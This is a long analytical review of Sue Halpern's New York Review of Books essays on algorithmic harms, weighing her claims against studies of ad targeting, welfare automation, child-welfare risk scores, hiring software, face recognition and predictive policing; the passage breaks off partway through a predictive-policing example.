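# Sue Halpern on algorithmic harms: her reviews of the critics of biased AI

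## 2016: data profiles, proxies and Halpern's review of Cathy O'Neil

Sue Halpern is a journalist and novelist who has reviewed books on technology for The New York Review of Books for more than a decade. In her essays there, she argues that automated scoring, profiling and surveillance already harm people, usually without their knowledge. According to the magazine's page about her, *Sue Halpern*, she is a regular contributor and a scholar in residence at Middlebury, a college in Vermont. She tends to use a batch of new books to make an argument of her own. The earliest of the four essays discussed here is *They Have, Right Now, Another You* (2016), on the profiles that companies build of their users. "The Known Known" (2018) covered privacy, "The Human Costs of AI" (2021) reviewed Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI* with three other books, and "The Coming Tech Autocracy" (2024) covered AI policy.

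Halpern defines an algorithm as a set of instructions for carrying out an operation. She worries about algorithms that sort, score or rank people. Programmers don't write all of these rule by rule. Often they give a machine-learning system past examples, called training data, and the system finds patterns and applies them to new cases. Halpern's example is an online beauty contest judged by a computer. The programmers had trained it mostly on photographs of white women, and nearly all the winners were white, although nobody had instructed it to prefer light skin. This is an example of algorithmic bias, a systematic difference in how a system treats groups of people, whatever its cause. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for something that nobody can measure directly, as a zip code can be for wealth.

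The 2016 essay reviews *Weapons of Math Destruction* by Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who worked on Wall Street before turning to data science, and *Virtual Competition* by Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke, which is about algorithms in commerce. Halpern draws on O'Neil in two passages and on Ezrachi and Stucke in one. O'Neil welcomed the review in a 2016 post on her blog, mathbabe, titled *In the New York Review of Books!*, and quoted Halpern's verdict that the book is "insightful and disturbing".

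### Halpern's test on herself

Halpern starts with Facebook. The Washington Post had reported that the company collected ninety-eight data points on each of its nearly two billion users. The data came from users' posts, from tracking their visits to any website with a "like" button, and from data brokers, which collect and sell personal information. Halpern looked up the interests Facebook had assigned to her for advertisers. They included gummy candy, flight attendants, the Republican Party, a wrestler called the Edge and the Japanese duo Puffy AmiYumi. Facebook also listed her as having liked a page on cookie dough, which she cannot eat because she has celiac disease, and one on Tyrannosaurus rex. The closest match she found to her real likes was the Tyrannosaurus rex page, because she had liked the page of the boxer Claressa Shields, whose nickname is "T-Rex".

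The Psychometrics Centre at Cambridge University offered businesses a more ambitious "predictor engine" that estimated personality, intelligence and politics from a person's likes. It classified Halpern as probably a man and slightly more conservative than liberal, although she had declared her affection for Bernie Sanders on the same site. It also classified her as single because she had liked 350.org, an environmental group whose founder had been her partner for thirty years.

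The method behind such guesses explains the mistakes. The paper *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* describes the version that Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel used. They began with a table of 55,000 columns, one for each thing a user could like, with a 1 for every like. They compressed these into 100 composite columns by singular value decomposition, which merges columns that tend to go together. They then predicted each user's characteristics from the resulting 100 numbers.

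Suppose that the people in the training data who liked 350.org were single more often than average. The like becomes a proxy for being single, and it pushes the estimate in that direction for every later user who likes the page. Halpern clicked because of her partner, but the table records only the like, not the reason for it. Even a correct average misleads about individuals. The engine reported that six in ten men with her likes were gay. If that figure was exactly right, calling each of them gay would still be wrong four times in ten, and the engine applied it to Halpern after mistaking her for a man.

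One woman's results cannot show how often the engine erred, and Halpern had every reason to pick the funny ones. Larger studies find that social media data can predict personal traits, but only modestly. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues in which traces on social media correlated with the five standard personality traits at between 0.29 and 0.40. A correlation of 0.40 accounts for about 16% of the variation between people. Income is a little easier to predict. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) reached a correlation of up to 0.43 in a sample of 2,623 Americans. An advertiser can make money by doing somewhat better than chance across a million users, but predictions this weak are not reliable for any particular user.

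The harm a wrong guess does depends on how it is used. A wrong entry for cookie dough wastes one advertisement. An employer who rejects an applicant because of a personality score never finds out how that person would have done the job, and so has no evidence for correcting a mistake. A poor credit score can count against someone with insurers and employers as well as banks, and some courts were already considering predictions of future crime in sentencing. Halpern argues that people laugh at errors like the first but trust the other predictions, though all of them rely on the same reasoning from group to individual.

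### O'Neil's harmful models

According to Scientific American's review of *Weapons of Math Destruction*, O'Neil condemns only models that are opaque, operate at scale and do damage. An opaque model has hidden workings, often because a company owns it, and the people it scores cannot find or contest a mistake. A model that operates at scale repeats one design error for everyone it reaches. Damage means that a person with a bad score loses something that matters.

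The case of Tim Clifford, a middle school English teacher in O'Neil's book, shows how an opaque model affects the people it scores. His school system used a "value-added" model, which estimates statistically how much a teacher improves pupils' results, and he scored 6 out of 100. As The American Prospect (2017) retells the case, he could find no flaw in his teaching, changed nothing, and scored 96 the next year.

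Halpern draws on O'Neil's complaint about proxies and her account of predatory advertising, but not on the three marks. One such proxy is a credit score that stands in for the likelihood of being a good employee. Predatory advertising, in O'Neil's account, uses zip codes, habits and status updates to "pinpoint people in great need and sell them false or overpriced promises". Marketers look for what they call the "pain point". People with poor credit see ads for payday loans, and people in dead-end jobs see ads for expensive courses at for-profit colleges. Halpern adds that police and intelligence agencies also buy from data brokers, partly to get round laws that limit what they may collect themselves.

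O'Neil's critics objected most strongly to her account of car insurance. She reports that Florida drivers with clean records and poor credit paid on average $1,552 more than drivers with excellent credit and a drunk-driving conviction. She infers that insurers use credit scores because overcharging vulnerable people is profitable. The American Prospect objected that the book neither justifies the figure nor gives the insurers' side. Insurers had begun testing in the 1990s whether credit scores helped to predict claims, and the scores may have predicted them better than driving records did. The objection is fair, and it separates two complaints that O'Neil and Halpern both conflate, inaccuracy and unfairness. Halpern's Facebook profile was inaccurate, but the insurance price might be accurate and still unfair, since it charges careful drivers more for being poor. Better data would not fix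 that. Julian Sanchez of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, accepted that such a price might wrong the poor but doubted that insurers should be the ones to bear the cost.

### Sweeney's study of arrest advertisements

Halpern cites research by the Harvard computer scientist Latanya Sweeney as evidence that advertising systems treat racial groups differently. According to Halpern, Sweeney "looked at 120,000 Google AdWords buys" by background-check companies and found that searches for typically Black names brought up ads suggesting a criminal past.

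The study itself is smaller and more careful. In *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, Sweeney (2013) collected 2,184 full names of real people whose first names earlier research had found mostly among Black or mostly among white babies. In autumn 2012 she searched for each name once on Google.com and once on Reuters.com, a news site that carried Google's ads. She cleared the browser's history each time and captured 5,337 ads. Instant Checkmate, a seller of background reports, was the largest advertiser and the only one of the main sellers of public records to use the word "arrest" in its ads.

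| Site | Name searched | Instant Checkmate ads | Suggesting an arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters.com | Black-identifying | 488 | 291 (60%) |
| Reuters.com | white-identifying | 638 | 308 (48%) |
| Google.com | Black-identifying | 366 | 335 (92%) |
| Google.com | white-identifying | 66 | 53 (80%) |

On Reuters.com, a Black-identifying name was 25% more likely to get an ad with the arrest wording, a gap that would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. The wording did not depend on whether the person had a record. Sweeney had none but her name got an arrest ad, while three women called Jill had records in the company's database and their names got neutral ads. There were exceptions to the racial pattern, such as Dustin, a white-identifying name with arrest wording in 81% of its ads on Reuters.com.

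The difference in the Google.com rows is larger than the percentages suggest. Instant Checkmate's ads appeared 366 times for Black-identifying names and 66 times for white-identifying ones, although the sample contained only 835 Black-identifying names and 1,349 white-identifying ones. This comparison is rough, because many of the white-identifying names belonged to people with a bigger presence online, but the difference is in the same direction as in the percentages.

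Halpern's figure of 120,000 does not appear in Sweeney's paper. It probably comes from a Reuters story, which eCampus News' *Professor finds profiling in ads for personal data website* (2012) summarises: Sweeney "ran more than 120,000 searches", testing 2,400 names 50 times each. The figure counts searches, and Sweeney had no access to what advertisers bought. Her paper mentions an extra capture of 50 hits per name across 30 websites but does not use it in its results. Halpern also writes as though a Black name simply brought up the ad, but Sweeney found a difference in how often it appeared. The error makes the evidence look stronger than it is, though the evidence still supports the same conclusion.

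### Whose fallibility?

Halpern concludes from cases like these that "the fallibility of human beings is written into the algorithms that humans write". She says that someone at the Cambridge centre decided that people who read The New York Review of Books are feminine. Taken literally, that is probably wrong, because the method Kosinski and his colleagues used derives such associations from the likes of thousands of users. The builders' choices about what to record and which traits to predict matter, but the builders did not need an opinion about readers of literary reviews.

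Sweeney's ads are a more serious example of the same point. An advertiser may give Google several texts for one search. Google's system shows them equally often at first, then favours whichever draws more clicks. Instant Checkmate told Sweeney that it had supplied the same texts for groups of last names, regardless of first names, and Google denied any racial profiling, as the BBC's *Google searches expose racial bias, says study of names* reported. Both statements could be true if the people searching clicked more often on "arrested?" beside a Black name. In *Can Computers Be Racist?*, by NPR's Laura Sydell, Christian Sandvig of the University of Michigan gives that explanation, saying that the algorithm "learned the racism of the search users". Sweeney left the cause open, and her data cannot establish it.

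Human prejudice can enter an algorithm through a programmer's rule, old records or the public's behaviour, and Halpern's sentence fits only the first of these well. O'Neil puts it better in *Why We Need Accountable Algorithms*, where she writes that algorithms "embed historical practices and patterns". Her example is the medical school at St George's Hospital in London, which automated its admissions using past decisions and reproduced the sexism and xenophobia in them. An inspector could read all of Google's code and find nothing about race. To find the bias, somebody has to enter names into the system and count the results, as Sweeney did.

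### Compared with whom?

O'Neil's essay opened a debate in the Cato Institute's online journal, and two of the three respondents asked what the alternative to a flawed model would be. Caleb Watney of the R Street Institute, a think tank in Washington, cited research showing that human judges treat defendants differently according to their weight or how African American their features look. He credited New Jersey's bail reform, which introduced risk-assessment software, with a 20% fall in the jail population in six months. The state changed its bail rules at the same time, so the figure doesn't isolate the software's effect. Sanchez argued that bias in hiring is hard to root out because it results from millions of decisions by people at thousands of firms, each of which looks defensible alone. A model trained on those decisions puts the bias in one place, where someone can measure and adjust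 it. Rules that make algorithms costly may just send employers back to human judgment, where the same bias is harder to see.

The third respondent, the journalist Laura Hudson, answered that a biased person can still take a chance on someone, and that algorithms should be shown to be fairer before institutions rely on them.

O'Neil had already conceded that algorithms are neither the only problem nor the biggest, and that powerful institutions had other tools before them. She demands that whoever runs a model track its errors and which groups they affect. She also wants the public, rather than the programmer, to decide how many false alarms are tolerable, for instance how many innocent families child-protection workers may investigate to find one abused child. She cites Australia's welfare department, whose automated debt system assumed that people earn the same amount all year. Automation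 repeated this mistake more often than a careless official could, and the department's letters to claimants went from 20,000 a year to 20,000 a month.

She has kept to this position. In a 2026 interview, SuperDataScience's *Weapons of Math Destruction, Ten Years On, with Dr. Cathy O'Neil*, the host sums up her view that secrecy, a lack of accountability and the impossibility of opting out make an algorithm terrifying, rather than difficult mathematics. This is a good but limited answer to Sanchez. A model is easier to audit than a thousand managers only if someone outside the firm has access to it. Sweeney could test Google's ads because anyone can type a name into a search box, but a rejected applicant has no such access to an employer's scoring software. Sanchez wanted to encourage companies to give outside researchers access. O'Neil expected few companies to pay for fairness while their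 competitors did not, so she asked for laws that would apply to all of them.

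## 2018: the books by Eubanks and Noble, and Halpern's essay on privacy

Jacob Weisberg reviewed Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality* and Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression* together in The New York Review of Books on 7 June 2018. Halpern's essay on privacy, "The Known Known", appeared there that September.

Much of Halpern's 2016 evidence came from advertising, where a wrong guess often does the person little harm. Eubanks, a political scientist at the University at Albany, studied public agencies, whose wrong decisions can leave a family without food or take away its children.

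### The digital poorhouse

In *Automating Inequality*, Eubanks (2018) argues that digital tracking and automated decisions hide poverty from the middle class and make it easier to refuse help. She calls the result the "digital poorhouse", after the county poorhouses that once kept destitute Americans out of sight. In an interview with CityLab (2018), she described it as the move from paper-based systems of control, which were already quite sophisticated, to digital systems that share their records. Her examples come from Indiana, Los Angeles and Pittsburgh.

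The Indiana case is the plainest of the three. Ernest Davis recounts in his review of *Automating Inequality* that in 2006 the state hired IBM and Affiliated Computer Services to modernise how it decided who could get food stamps, cash benefits and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Until then, a family dealt with a caseworker in a county office, who knew the file and could ring up about a missing payslip. The contractors replaced this with online forms, call centres and a central office that scanned faxed documents. Each task went to whichever worker was free, so nobody was responsible for a whole case.

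A forgotten signature, a page lost in scanning or a missed telephone appointment left an application incomplete. When the deadline passed, the system recorded a "failure to cooperate" and the state denied the application, often without telling the applicant what was missing. The software did not distinguish a person who refused to supply a document from one who had faxed it to an office that lost it. The state cut off Omega Young's Medicaid after she missed an appointment because she was in hospital with cancer, and she won her appeal the day after she died.

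Indiana denied about a million applications in three years. Some of those applicants were ineligible, so not every denial was a mistake, but Eubanks reports that there were 54% more denials than in the previous three years. Governor Mitch Daniels cancelled the contract in October 2009, the state brought back some local casework, and the two sides sued each other. In 2016 Indiana's Supreme Court held that IBM had materially breached the contract. The damage came from a fixed rule about incomplete files and the removal of the people who used to fix them, and none of it involved machine learning.

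In Los Angeles, homeless people answer a long survey about their health, history and the risks they run, and an algorithm ranks tens of thousands of them for far too few homes. The ranking may well direct homes to the people in most danger, but it doesn't increase the number of homes. People who don't get one have still handed over their information, and according to Socialist Worker's *Let them eat data*, the survey's operators could pass it to the police without consent or a warrant.

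### Allegheny County's risk score

Eubanks's third case, from Pennsylvania, is harder to judge. Rebecca Tushnet, who reviewed the book for Jotwell, thought Indiana's system was terrible and Los Angeles's was a little bad, but found it "very hard to tell" with Pennsylvania's.

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. Pennsylvania law requires an investigation of every report of child abuse. For other reports, mostly of neglect, the county's call screeners choose which to investigate, and the tool gives them a risk score. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, list its inputs as earlier reports about the family, the family's dealings with the courts, jail and other county services, and the child's birth record. Race is not an input.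 The tool estimates the chance that a court will remove each child from home within two years, and the screener sees the household's highest score on a scale from 1 to 20.

Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes the rules for using it. The default is to investigate if the score is 18 to 20 and a child under 16 lives in the home, and not to investigate if the score is 12 or less and no child there is under seven. Supervisors can override either default, and the investigator who visits the family never learns the score.

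The tool uses a child's removal from home, which requires a judge's approval, as a proxy for serious mistreatment. Its first version also predicted whether someone would report the family again, which even a neighbour with a grudge can do. The county later dropped that outcome because high scores could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

Eubanks's main objection is that the county's data includes extensive records of families' use of public services, but nothing about the therapy or drug treatment that families pay for privately. She argues that the model therefore treats poverty as a sign of bad parenting.

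The county published a reply to Eubanks's piece in January 2018 and still lists it on its page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, with the comment that the piece had "numerous inaccuracies". Eubanks (2018) answered on her website. The county had denied that the tool targeted poor families, and she quoted its head of data analysis, Erin Dalton: "We definitely oversample the poor." Dalton had added that the data could still help to protect children. The county also denied that a high score automatically triggers an investigation, since a supervisor can stop it. Eubanks replied that a process which goes ahead unless somebody stops it is automatic. The county's page describes the highest scores as cases that "must be investigated", which supports her view. However, screeners sent only 61% of such reports for investigation from December 2016 to November 2018, which supports the county's.

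She also pointed out that staff threw out 30% of the highest-risk cases, and took this as a sign of a high error rate. The overrides show that staff disagreed with the score, but not that the score was wrong. She had a stronger case for requesting the model's weights, because the county had published the list of variables but not how much each one counted or in which direction. No outsider could work out how receiving benefits affected a family's score.

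### What the evaluations found

The county defends its model by comparing it with the decisions screeners made before its introduction. Its analysis found that they had dismissed 27% of the highest-risk reports and investigated 48% of the lowest-risk ones, although these risk levels are the model's own estimates.

The county hired Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert of Stanford University to carry out the first impact evaluation. He compared about 31,000 children reported before the county adopted the tool with about 34,000 reported afterwards. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that a larger share of the investigated children turned out to need help. The investigators had not seen the scores, so the scores could not have influenced that finding. The gap between Black and white children in opened cases narrowed,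 partly because investigators opened more cases for white children. But slightly more of the children aged four to six whom screeners had turned away were reported again, and screeners became no more consistent with one another. The county had changed its rules on home visits at the same time, which probably explains the result for that age group and makes the score's effect hard to isolate.

Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities,"* asked what would have happened if the county had simply followed the score. They used the county's records from 2015 to 2018 to count the children whom screeners sent for investigation.

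| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Screeners with the score | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The score alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Used alone, the score would have more than doubled the racial gap. The county has never used it that way, and with people making the decisions the gap hardly changed. The same work shows how fragile claims about accuracy are. In the first analysis, the score alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the screeners. After the county supplied corrected data, the score was 2 points less accurate than the screeners.

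Rittenhouse and her co-authors found a larger improvement over a longer period. They studied 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool was introduced, reports involving Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than those involving white children. Afterwards, the gap shrank by 3.3 points overall and by 6 points, or about 65%, among the highest-risk reports. The gap in removals within three months fell by 1.7 points, roughly half, though that estimate barely meets the loosest standard commonly used for statistical significance. The share of reports that led to an investigation confirming nothing fell from 24.8% to 20.2% for Black children and from 21.7% to 17.8% for white children.

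Two of the three authors built the tool under contract to the county, which they disclose. They also report that the overall gap in screening dropped sharply in the first year and then widened again, and that only the improvement among high-risk reports lasted. They think the default to investigate accounted for much of the effect, more than the number itself. The county's 2024 review had cited an earlier draft that reported bigger effects, including an 83% cut in the gap among the highest-risk reports.

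The best evidence that such a score can help children comes from a trial of a similar tool in Larimer County, Colorado. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, randomly chose the reports for which teams of social workers could consult the score, in a sample of 4,681. Hospital admissions for injury were 21% lower among children whose teams had access, and those teams did not investigate more families overall. Because access was randomised, simultaneous policy changes cannot explain the difference, whereas they might in the Pittsburgh studies. The trial provides less evidence about race, because only 4% of the children were Black.

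Both counties left the decision with people. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a technical fault in Pittsburgh that showed screeners wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, they found that the screeners' decisions followed the correct scores, which they had not seen, more closely than the wrong scores they were shown. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) used transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the workers ignored middling scores, noticed extreme ones and seldom changed their minds to match them.

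These studies weaken the charge that the score made racial disparities worse. They are a weaker reply to Eubanks, who wrote chiefly about class. The gap between Black and white families could shrink even if the model still had data only on people who use public services. The Colorado trial gives her some support on income. Grimon and Mills estimate that following the score mechanically would have put low-income children under more surveillance than the workers did. The ACLU's *How Policy Hidden in an Algorithm is Threatening Families* reports that the Pittsburgh tool could rate households with a disabled member as higher risk, and that other designs might have discriminated less at about the same accuracy.

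Families cannot check any of this because neither they nor their lawyers are allowed to know the score, according to an Associated Press investigation published by the Pulitzer Center. Lauren and Andrew Hackney, whose baby daughter the county took into care, wondered whether their disabilities had counted against them, according to ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* Oregon stopped using a similar tool in 2022 over concerns about race. Allegheny County has kept its tool, which the county's current page describes as a support for professional judgment.

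### Noble's search for "black girls"

Safiya Noble, a scholar of information studies at the University of California, Los Angeles, typed "black girls" into Google while looking for things that might interest her stepdaughter and nieces. The first result was a pornographic site. In *Algorithms of Oppression*, she treats such results as a form of "technological redlining", after the practice by which American lenders marked Black neighbourhoods as bad risks and refused mortgages there. Her term covers digital decisions that profile people by race and reinforce old inequalities, usually without an announced policy.

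Noble's explanation starts from the fact that Google makes its money from advertising. She argues that the search page is a commercial space in which businesses compete for words, though people treat it like a library catalogue. Advertisers bid for keywords, and site owners pay specialists to push their pages up the unpaid results. The pornography industry had the money and skill to capture the phrase "black girls", and Black girls had no comparable means of taking it back. Google does not sell places in its unpaid results, so the influence of money there is indirect, and Noble could not inspect the ranking system to measure it. Her searches show what appeared on the page, but not how much of it came from paid optimisation, clicks or what people had published.

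Google changed the results for Noble's best-known example in 2012, some months after she had written about them in the magazine *Bitch*, though she did not claim that her article was the cause. The change was narrow, and the wider pattern she had found persisted. In 2020 Leon Yin and Aaron Sankin of The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, tried Google's Keyword Planner, which suggests search terms to advertisers. Most of its suggestions for "Black girls", "Latina girls" and "Asian girls" were pornographic, while it made no suggestions for "White girls". Google blocked the suggestions after the reporters contacted the company. An audit by Aleksandra Urman and Mykola Makhortykh in 2022 found that Google's text results still sexualised women, especially those from the global South and East.

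Critics can object that both books attribute to software injustices that are much older. American welfare offices humiliated applicants long before they used computers, and pornographers demeaned Black women before Google existed. Child-welfare screeners in Pittsburgh investigated Black families more often without the software's risk scores than with them.

Eubanks accepts the history, and the poorhouse in her title phrase refers to it. She answers that the new tools amplify old habits by applying them faster and to more people, and that they let officials avoid a political choice by presenting it as a technical one. Noble answers that a company is responsible for its search results, and cannot claim only to reflect society, when it decides what counts as relevant, earns money from the page and can change a result that embarrasses it. The Indiana case supports Eubanks, since denials rose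 with the new system. The Pittsburgh case supports her only in part, because the bias there existed before the software, which may have reduced it a little with people supervising it.

### "The Known Known"

Halpern's essay examines the same institutions through privacy law. The books she reviews include Sarah Igo's *The Known Citizen*, a history of privacy in America, and Cyrus Farivar's *Habeas Data*, on surveillance and the courts. She argues that the law trails technology. In *Olmstead*, the Supreme Court decided that police who tapped a bootlegger's telephone had done him no injury, because they had not physically entered his property. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, warning that the government would find ways to reproduce private papers in court without removing them from the drawer. Halpern thinks his prediction has come true. She writes that by the time a court or legislature deals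 with one device, the police have often replaced it with something more invasive. Farivar believes they will push the limits "until they are told to stop".

Her main example is a database that the Department of Homeland Security was building. It would hold face images, some from airlines, along with fingerprints, iris scans, DNA data, descriptions of scars and tattoos, and maps of people's relationships drawn from social media. The department planned to share the database with local police and some foreign governments. The department already held fingerprints from 220 million people. Government databases contained the faces of more than half of Americans, many of them included only because they had renewed a driving licence. Axon, the largest American supplier of police body cameras, was considering adding face recognition to its cameras. Halpern mentions that the software is unreliable on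 dark skin, a subject she took up again in 2021.

Mobile carriers were passing customers' real-time locations to a firm called LocationSmart, which sold the data. One buyer, Securus, let its own customers track anyone with a phone, without a warrant. Halpern had described this trade in 2016, when she wrote that agencies buy from data brokers information that the law restricts them from collecting.

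Halpern incorrectly writes that the number of Americans targeted under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act had tripled in a year. That section allows intelligence agencies to target only foreigners outside the country, although they also collect some Americans' messages in the process. The number that roughly tripled in the government's report for 2017 was the count of phone records the National Security Agency collected, which rose from 151 million to 534 million. Halpern gives the 534 million figure correctly in her next sentence.

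Halpern has little faith in Congress. She quotes Senator Mark Warner's admission that if left alone, "we're gonna mess it up", and notes that the House had again refused to fund the Office of Technology Assessment, which used to advise members on technical questions. She also expects little from having companies design privacy into their products, given Facebook's record. She ends more hopefully, citing new laws in Vermont, California and Colorado and polls in which two thirds of Americans wanted stricter rules.

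Halpern is closest to Eubanks when she describes information collected for one purpose being used for another. Her best example is the Social Security number. In the 1930s officials promised to keep the records behind it confidential, but during the war they began opening them to the military, the police and the tax authorities. The Los Angeles housing survey fits the same pattern, as does the Pittsburgh score, which counts the records of people who once asked the county for help as signs of risk. Noble's example fits less well, because Google needed no information about any particular Black girl to return those results.

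They also differ over who gets hurt. Halpern writes mostly about citizens and users in general, and describes a threat to anyone with a phone or a driving licence. Eubanks and Noble write about poor people and Black women, who encounter these systems earlier and have fewer ways to avoid them. Eubanks said in a 2018 interview that privacy was not the first thing the people in her book talked about, or even the fifth. They wanted to decide for themselves how to raise their children, spend their money and choose where to live. The remedies therefore differ. The California law that Halpern welcomed lets residents ask a business such as Facebook what it knows about them and tell it to delete the data. It does not cover government agencies, so a similar law in Pennsylvania would not get a mother in Pittsburgh her score.

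## 2021: Halpern on biased hiring, face recognition, policing and sentencing

"The Human Costs of AI" appeared in The New York Review of Books on 21 October 2021. Much of the essay is about harm that AI systems were already doing, though its last part is about human-level AI. Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft who co-founded the AI Now Institute at New York University, argues in *Atlas of AI* that AI depends on extracting minerals, labour and data. The minerals include lithium for batteries, and she starts her tour beside the brine ponds of a mine in Nevada. The labour includes people who earn pennies for each small task. The data includes police mug shots and the emails of Enron's employees. A federal regulator published the emails after the company went bankrupt, and developers then used them to train language software. Jansen and Pooley, in *Neither Artificial nor Intelligent*, describe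 Crawford as the more radical of the two authors they review, because she thinks AI strengthens people who are already powerful and she wants a "politics of refusal" rather than more codes of ethics. Halpern makes most use of the point about data, since she agrees with O'Neil that old records carry old prejudices.

### Hiring software

Halpern's first example is a program that Amazon's developers wrote to score software engineers' résumés. She writes that they trained it on the résumés of people the company had hired over ten years, almost all of them men, and found that it recommended only men.

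The story comes from Reuters. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) told it differently. Five unnamed people who knew the project told Dastin that the training data consisted of résumés people had submitted to Amazon, whether or not it hired them. Most came from men. The developers built 500 models for different jobs and places and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms. The models gave little weight to skills that most programmers list and favoured verbs more common on men's résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". They marked down graduates of two women's colleges and any résumé containing the word "women's", as in the name of a chess club. The developers neutralised the terms they had noticed, but could not be sure that the models would not use other proxies for sex.

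Dastin reports that the program often recommended unqualified people, with results close to random, not that it recommended only men. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. According to his sources, recruiters looked at the rankings but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. The case is good evidence of how a model picks up bias, but Dastin does not identify anybody who lost a job because of it.

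Much stronger evidence appeared in 2026. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers, all of which used algorithms from one vendor. *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds* (General, 2026) identifies the platform as pymetrics, which Harver now owns. Under American employment law, a selection method has an "adverse impact" when it passes one group at a substantially lower rate than another. Regulators' rule of thumb is a rate below four fifths of the most successful group's. About 26% of applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants went to positions where the algorithm had an adverse impact on their group. General reports that about 29,000 more applications from Asian job seekers would have advanced if they had passed at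 the same rate as the most successful group for each position.

Earlier audits missed this because they pooled all the vendor's positions. For example, an algorithm might pass 30 of 100 Black applicants and 50 of 100 white applicants for one job, and the reverse for another. In the pooled figures both groups pass at 40%, so an auditor finds nothing wrong, even though in each job one group passes at only 60% of the other's rate.

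Bommasani and colleagues also found that more applicants were rejected everywhere they applied than would have been if each employer had decided independently. If a manager misjudges an applicant, the applicant can try another firm, but if software makes the error, the next firm may use the same software. O'Neil had warned of this kind of repeated error. However, a low pass rate does not prove that the algorithm misjudged anyone, and an employer can defend a test in court by showing that it measures something the job requires.

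Applicants who sue may struggle even to prove that an algorithm scored them. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He says employers using its platform rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, reports that in June Judge Rita Lin let most of the claims go ahead, including the claim that the software treats gaps in employment as a proxy for disability. Workday says that its technology evaluates only qualifications and that the company tests its products for bias.

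More than 15,000 people have joined the age part of the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday asked the judge on 10 November to break up this group, arguing that most members have no evidence that its AI features scored or ranked them. Each employer decides whether to switch those features on, and Workday says the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silences from 112 employers that had them on and nearly 500 that did not. Rachel Goodman of the ACLU foresaw this difficulty in Dastin's article, acknowledging that candidates might never know an employer had used such a tool. The judge will hear Workday's motion on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

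### Classifying a face and matching one

Halpern next cites Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 study of three commercial face-analysis systems. The systems misidentified the gender of white men about 1% of the time. For darker-skinned women, the error rate was nearly 35% in two systems and 21% in the third. Halpern says the builders trained the systems mostly on people who looked like themselves. That is a likely cause, as it was in the beauty contest, but the researchers tested only the finished products, so they could not tell from the error rates what training data the companies had used.

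Halpern then moves directly to Robert Williams, a Black man whom Detroit police arrested in January 2020 for stealing nearly $4,000 of goods from a shop. He was innocent. The software in the test was a gender classifier, which takes one face and chooses between two labels. The software in Williams's case was a matching system, which turns a face into a list of numbers, compares it with the lists for all the photographs in a database, and returns the closest. If the thief's photograph is not in the database, the closest face belongs to somebody else. Close resemblances also become more likely as the database grows, and Halpern reports that police databases include about 641 million licence and identity photographs from 21 states. An error rate for guessing gender is therefore a poor guide to how often a search returns the wrong man.

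Third Bit's *Algorithmic Criminal Justice* (2026) recounts that a Michigan State Police system had matched an image from the shop's camera to Williams. At the station he held the image beside his face and told the officers he hoped they did not think all Black men looked alike. Halpern blames "a badly trained facial recognition system". Better training might have helped, but the picture was grainy, and the police arrested him without physical evidence connecting him to the theft. A match can give detectives someone to investigate, but it is not enough to justify an arrest.

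Third Bit calls this the first documented wrongful arrest to result directly from face recognition. Salon (2026) reports that in the last few years police have used such tools to arrest scores of people, many of whom turned out to have been miles from the crime. Nijeer Parks, another man whom police wrongly jailed, said in WHYY's *Biased Intelligence* that when you enter a jail "there is no guarantee that you're going to walk out".

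Soon after the 2018 test, all three companies released new versions of their classifiers that made far fewer mistakes on darker-skinned women. In a 2024 settlement with Williams, the Detroit police department agreed not to arrest anyone based on a face-recognition match alone.

Halpern also objects to software that claims to read emotions. The company Affectiva says it can measure how people respond to an advertisement from tiny facial movements. Lemonade, an online insurer, announced that its AI looked for signs of fraud, including "non-verbal cues", in the videos customers send with their claims. In a University of Maryland study that Halpern cites, such software was more likely to classify Black faces than white faces as angry. More varied training data might shrink that difference, but the software would still depend on the assumption that everyone shows a given feeling in the same way,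 which Halpern doubts. An honest customer with an unusual manner could still look like a fraud.

### Predictive policing

Predictive policing software, as Inquest describes it, is supposed to forecast where crimes may happen and who might be involved. Halpern argues that its use in places such as Los Angeles produces a feedback loop, in which the software's output changes the data it later learns from. Police go where the most crime is on record. With more police there, they make more arrests for minor offences, and those arrests become the reason to send still more police.

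An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Two districts, North and South, have the same amount of minor crime. Each patrol car records ten offences a year wherever it goes. The police have ten cars and, out of habit, start with six in the North. At the end of each year the software moves one car to the district with more recorded crime.

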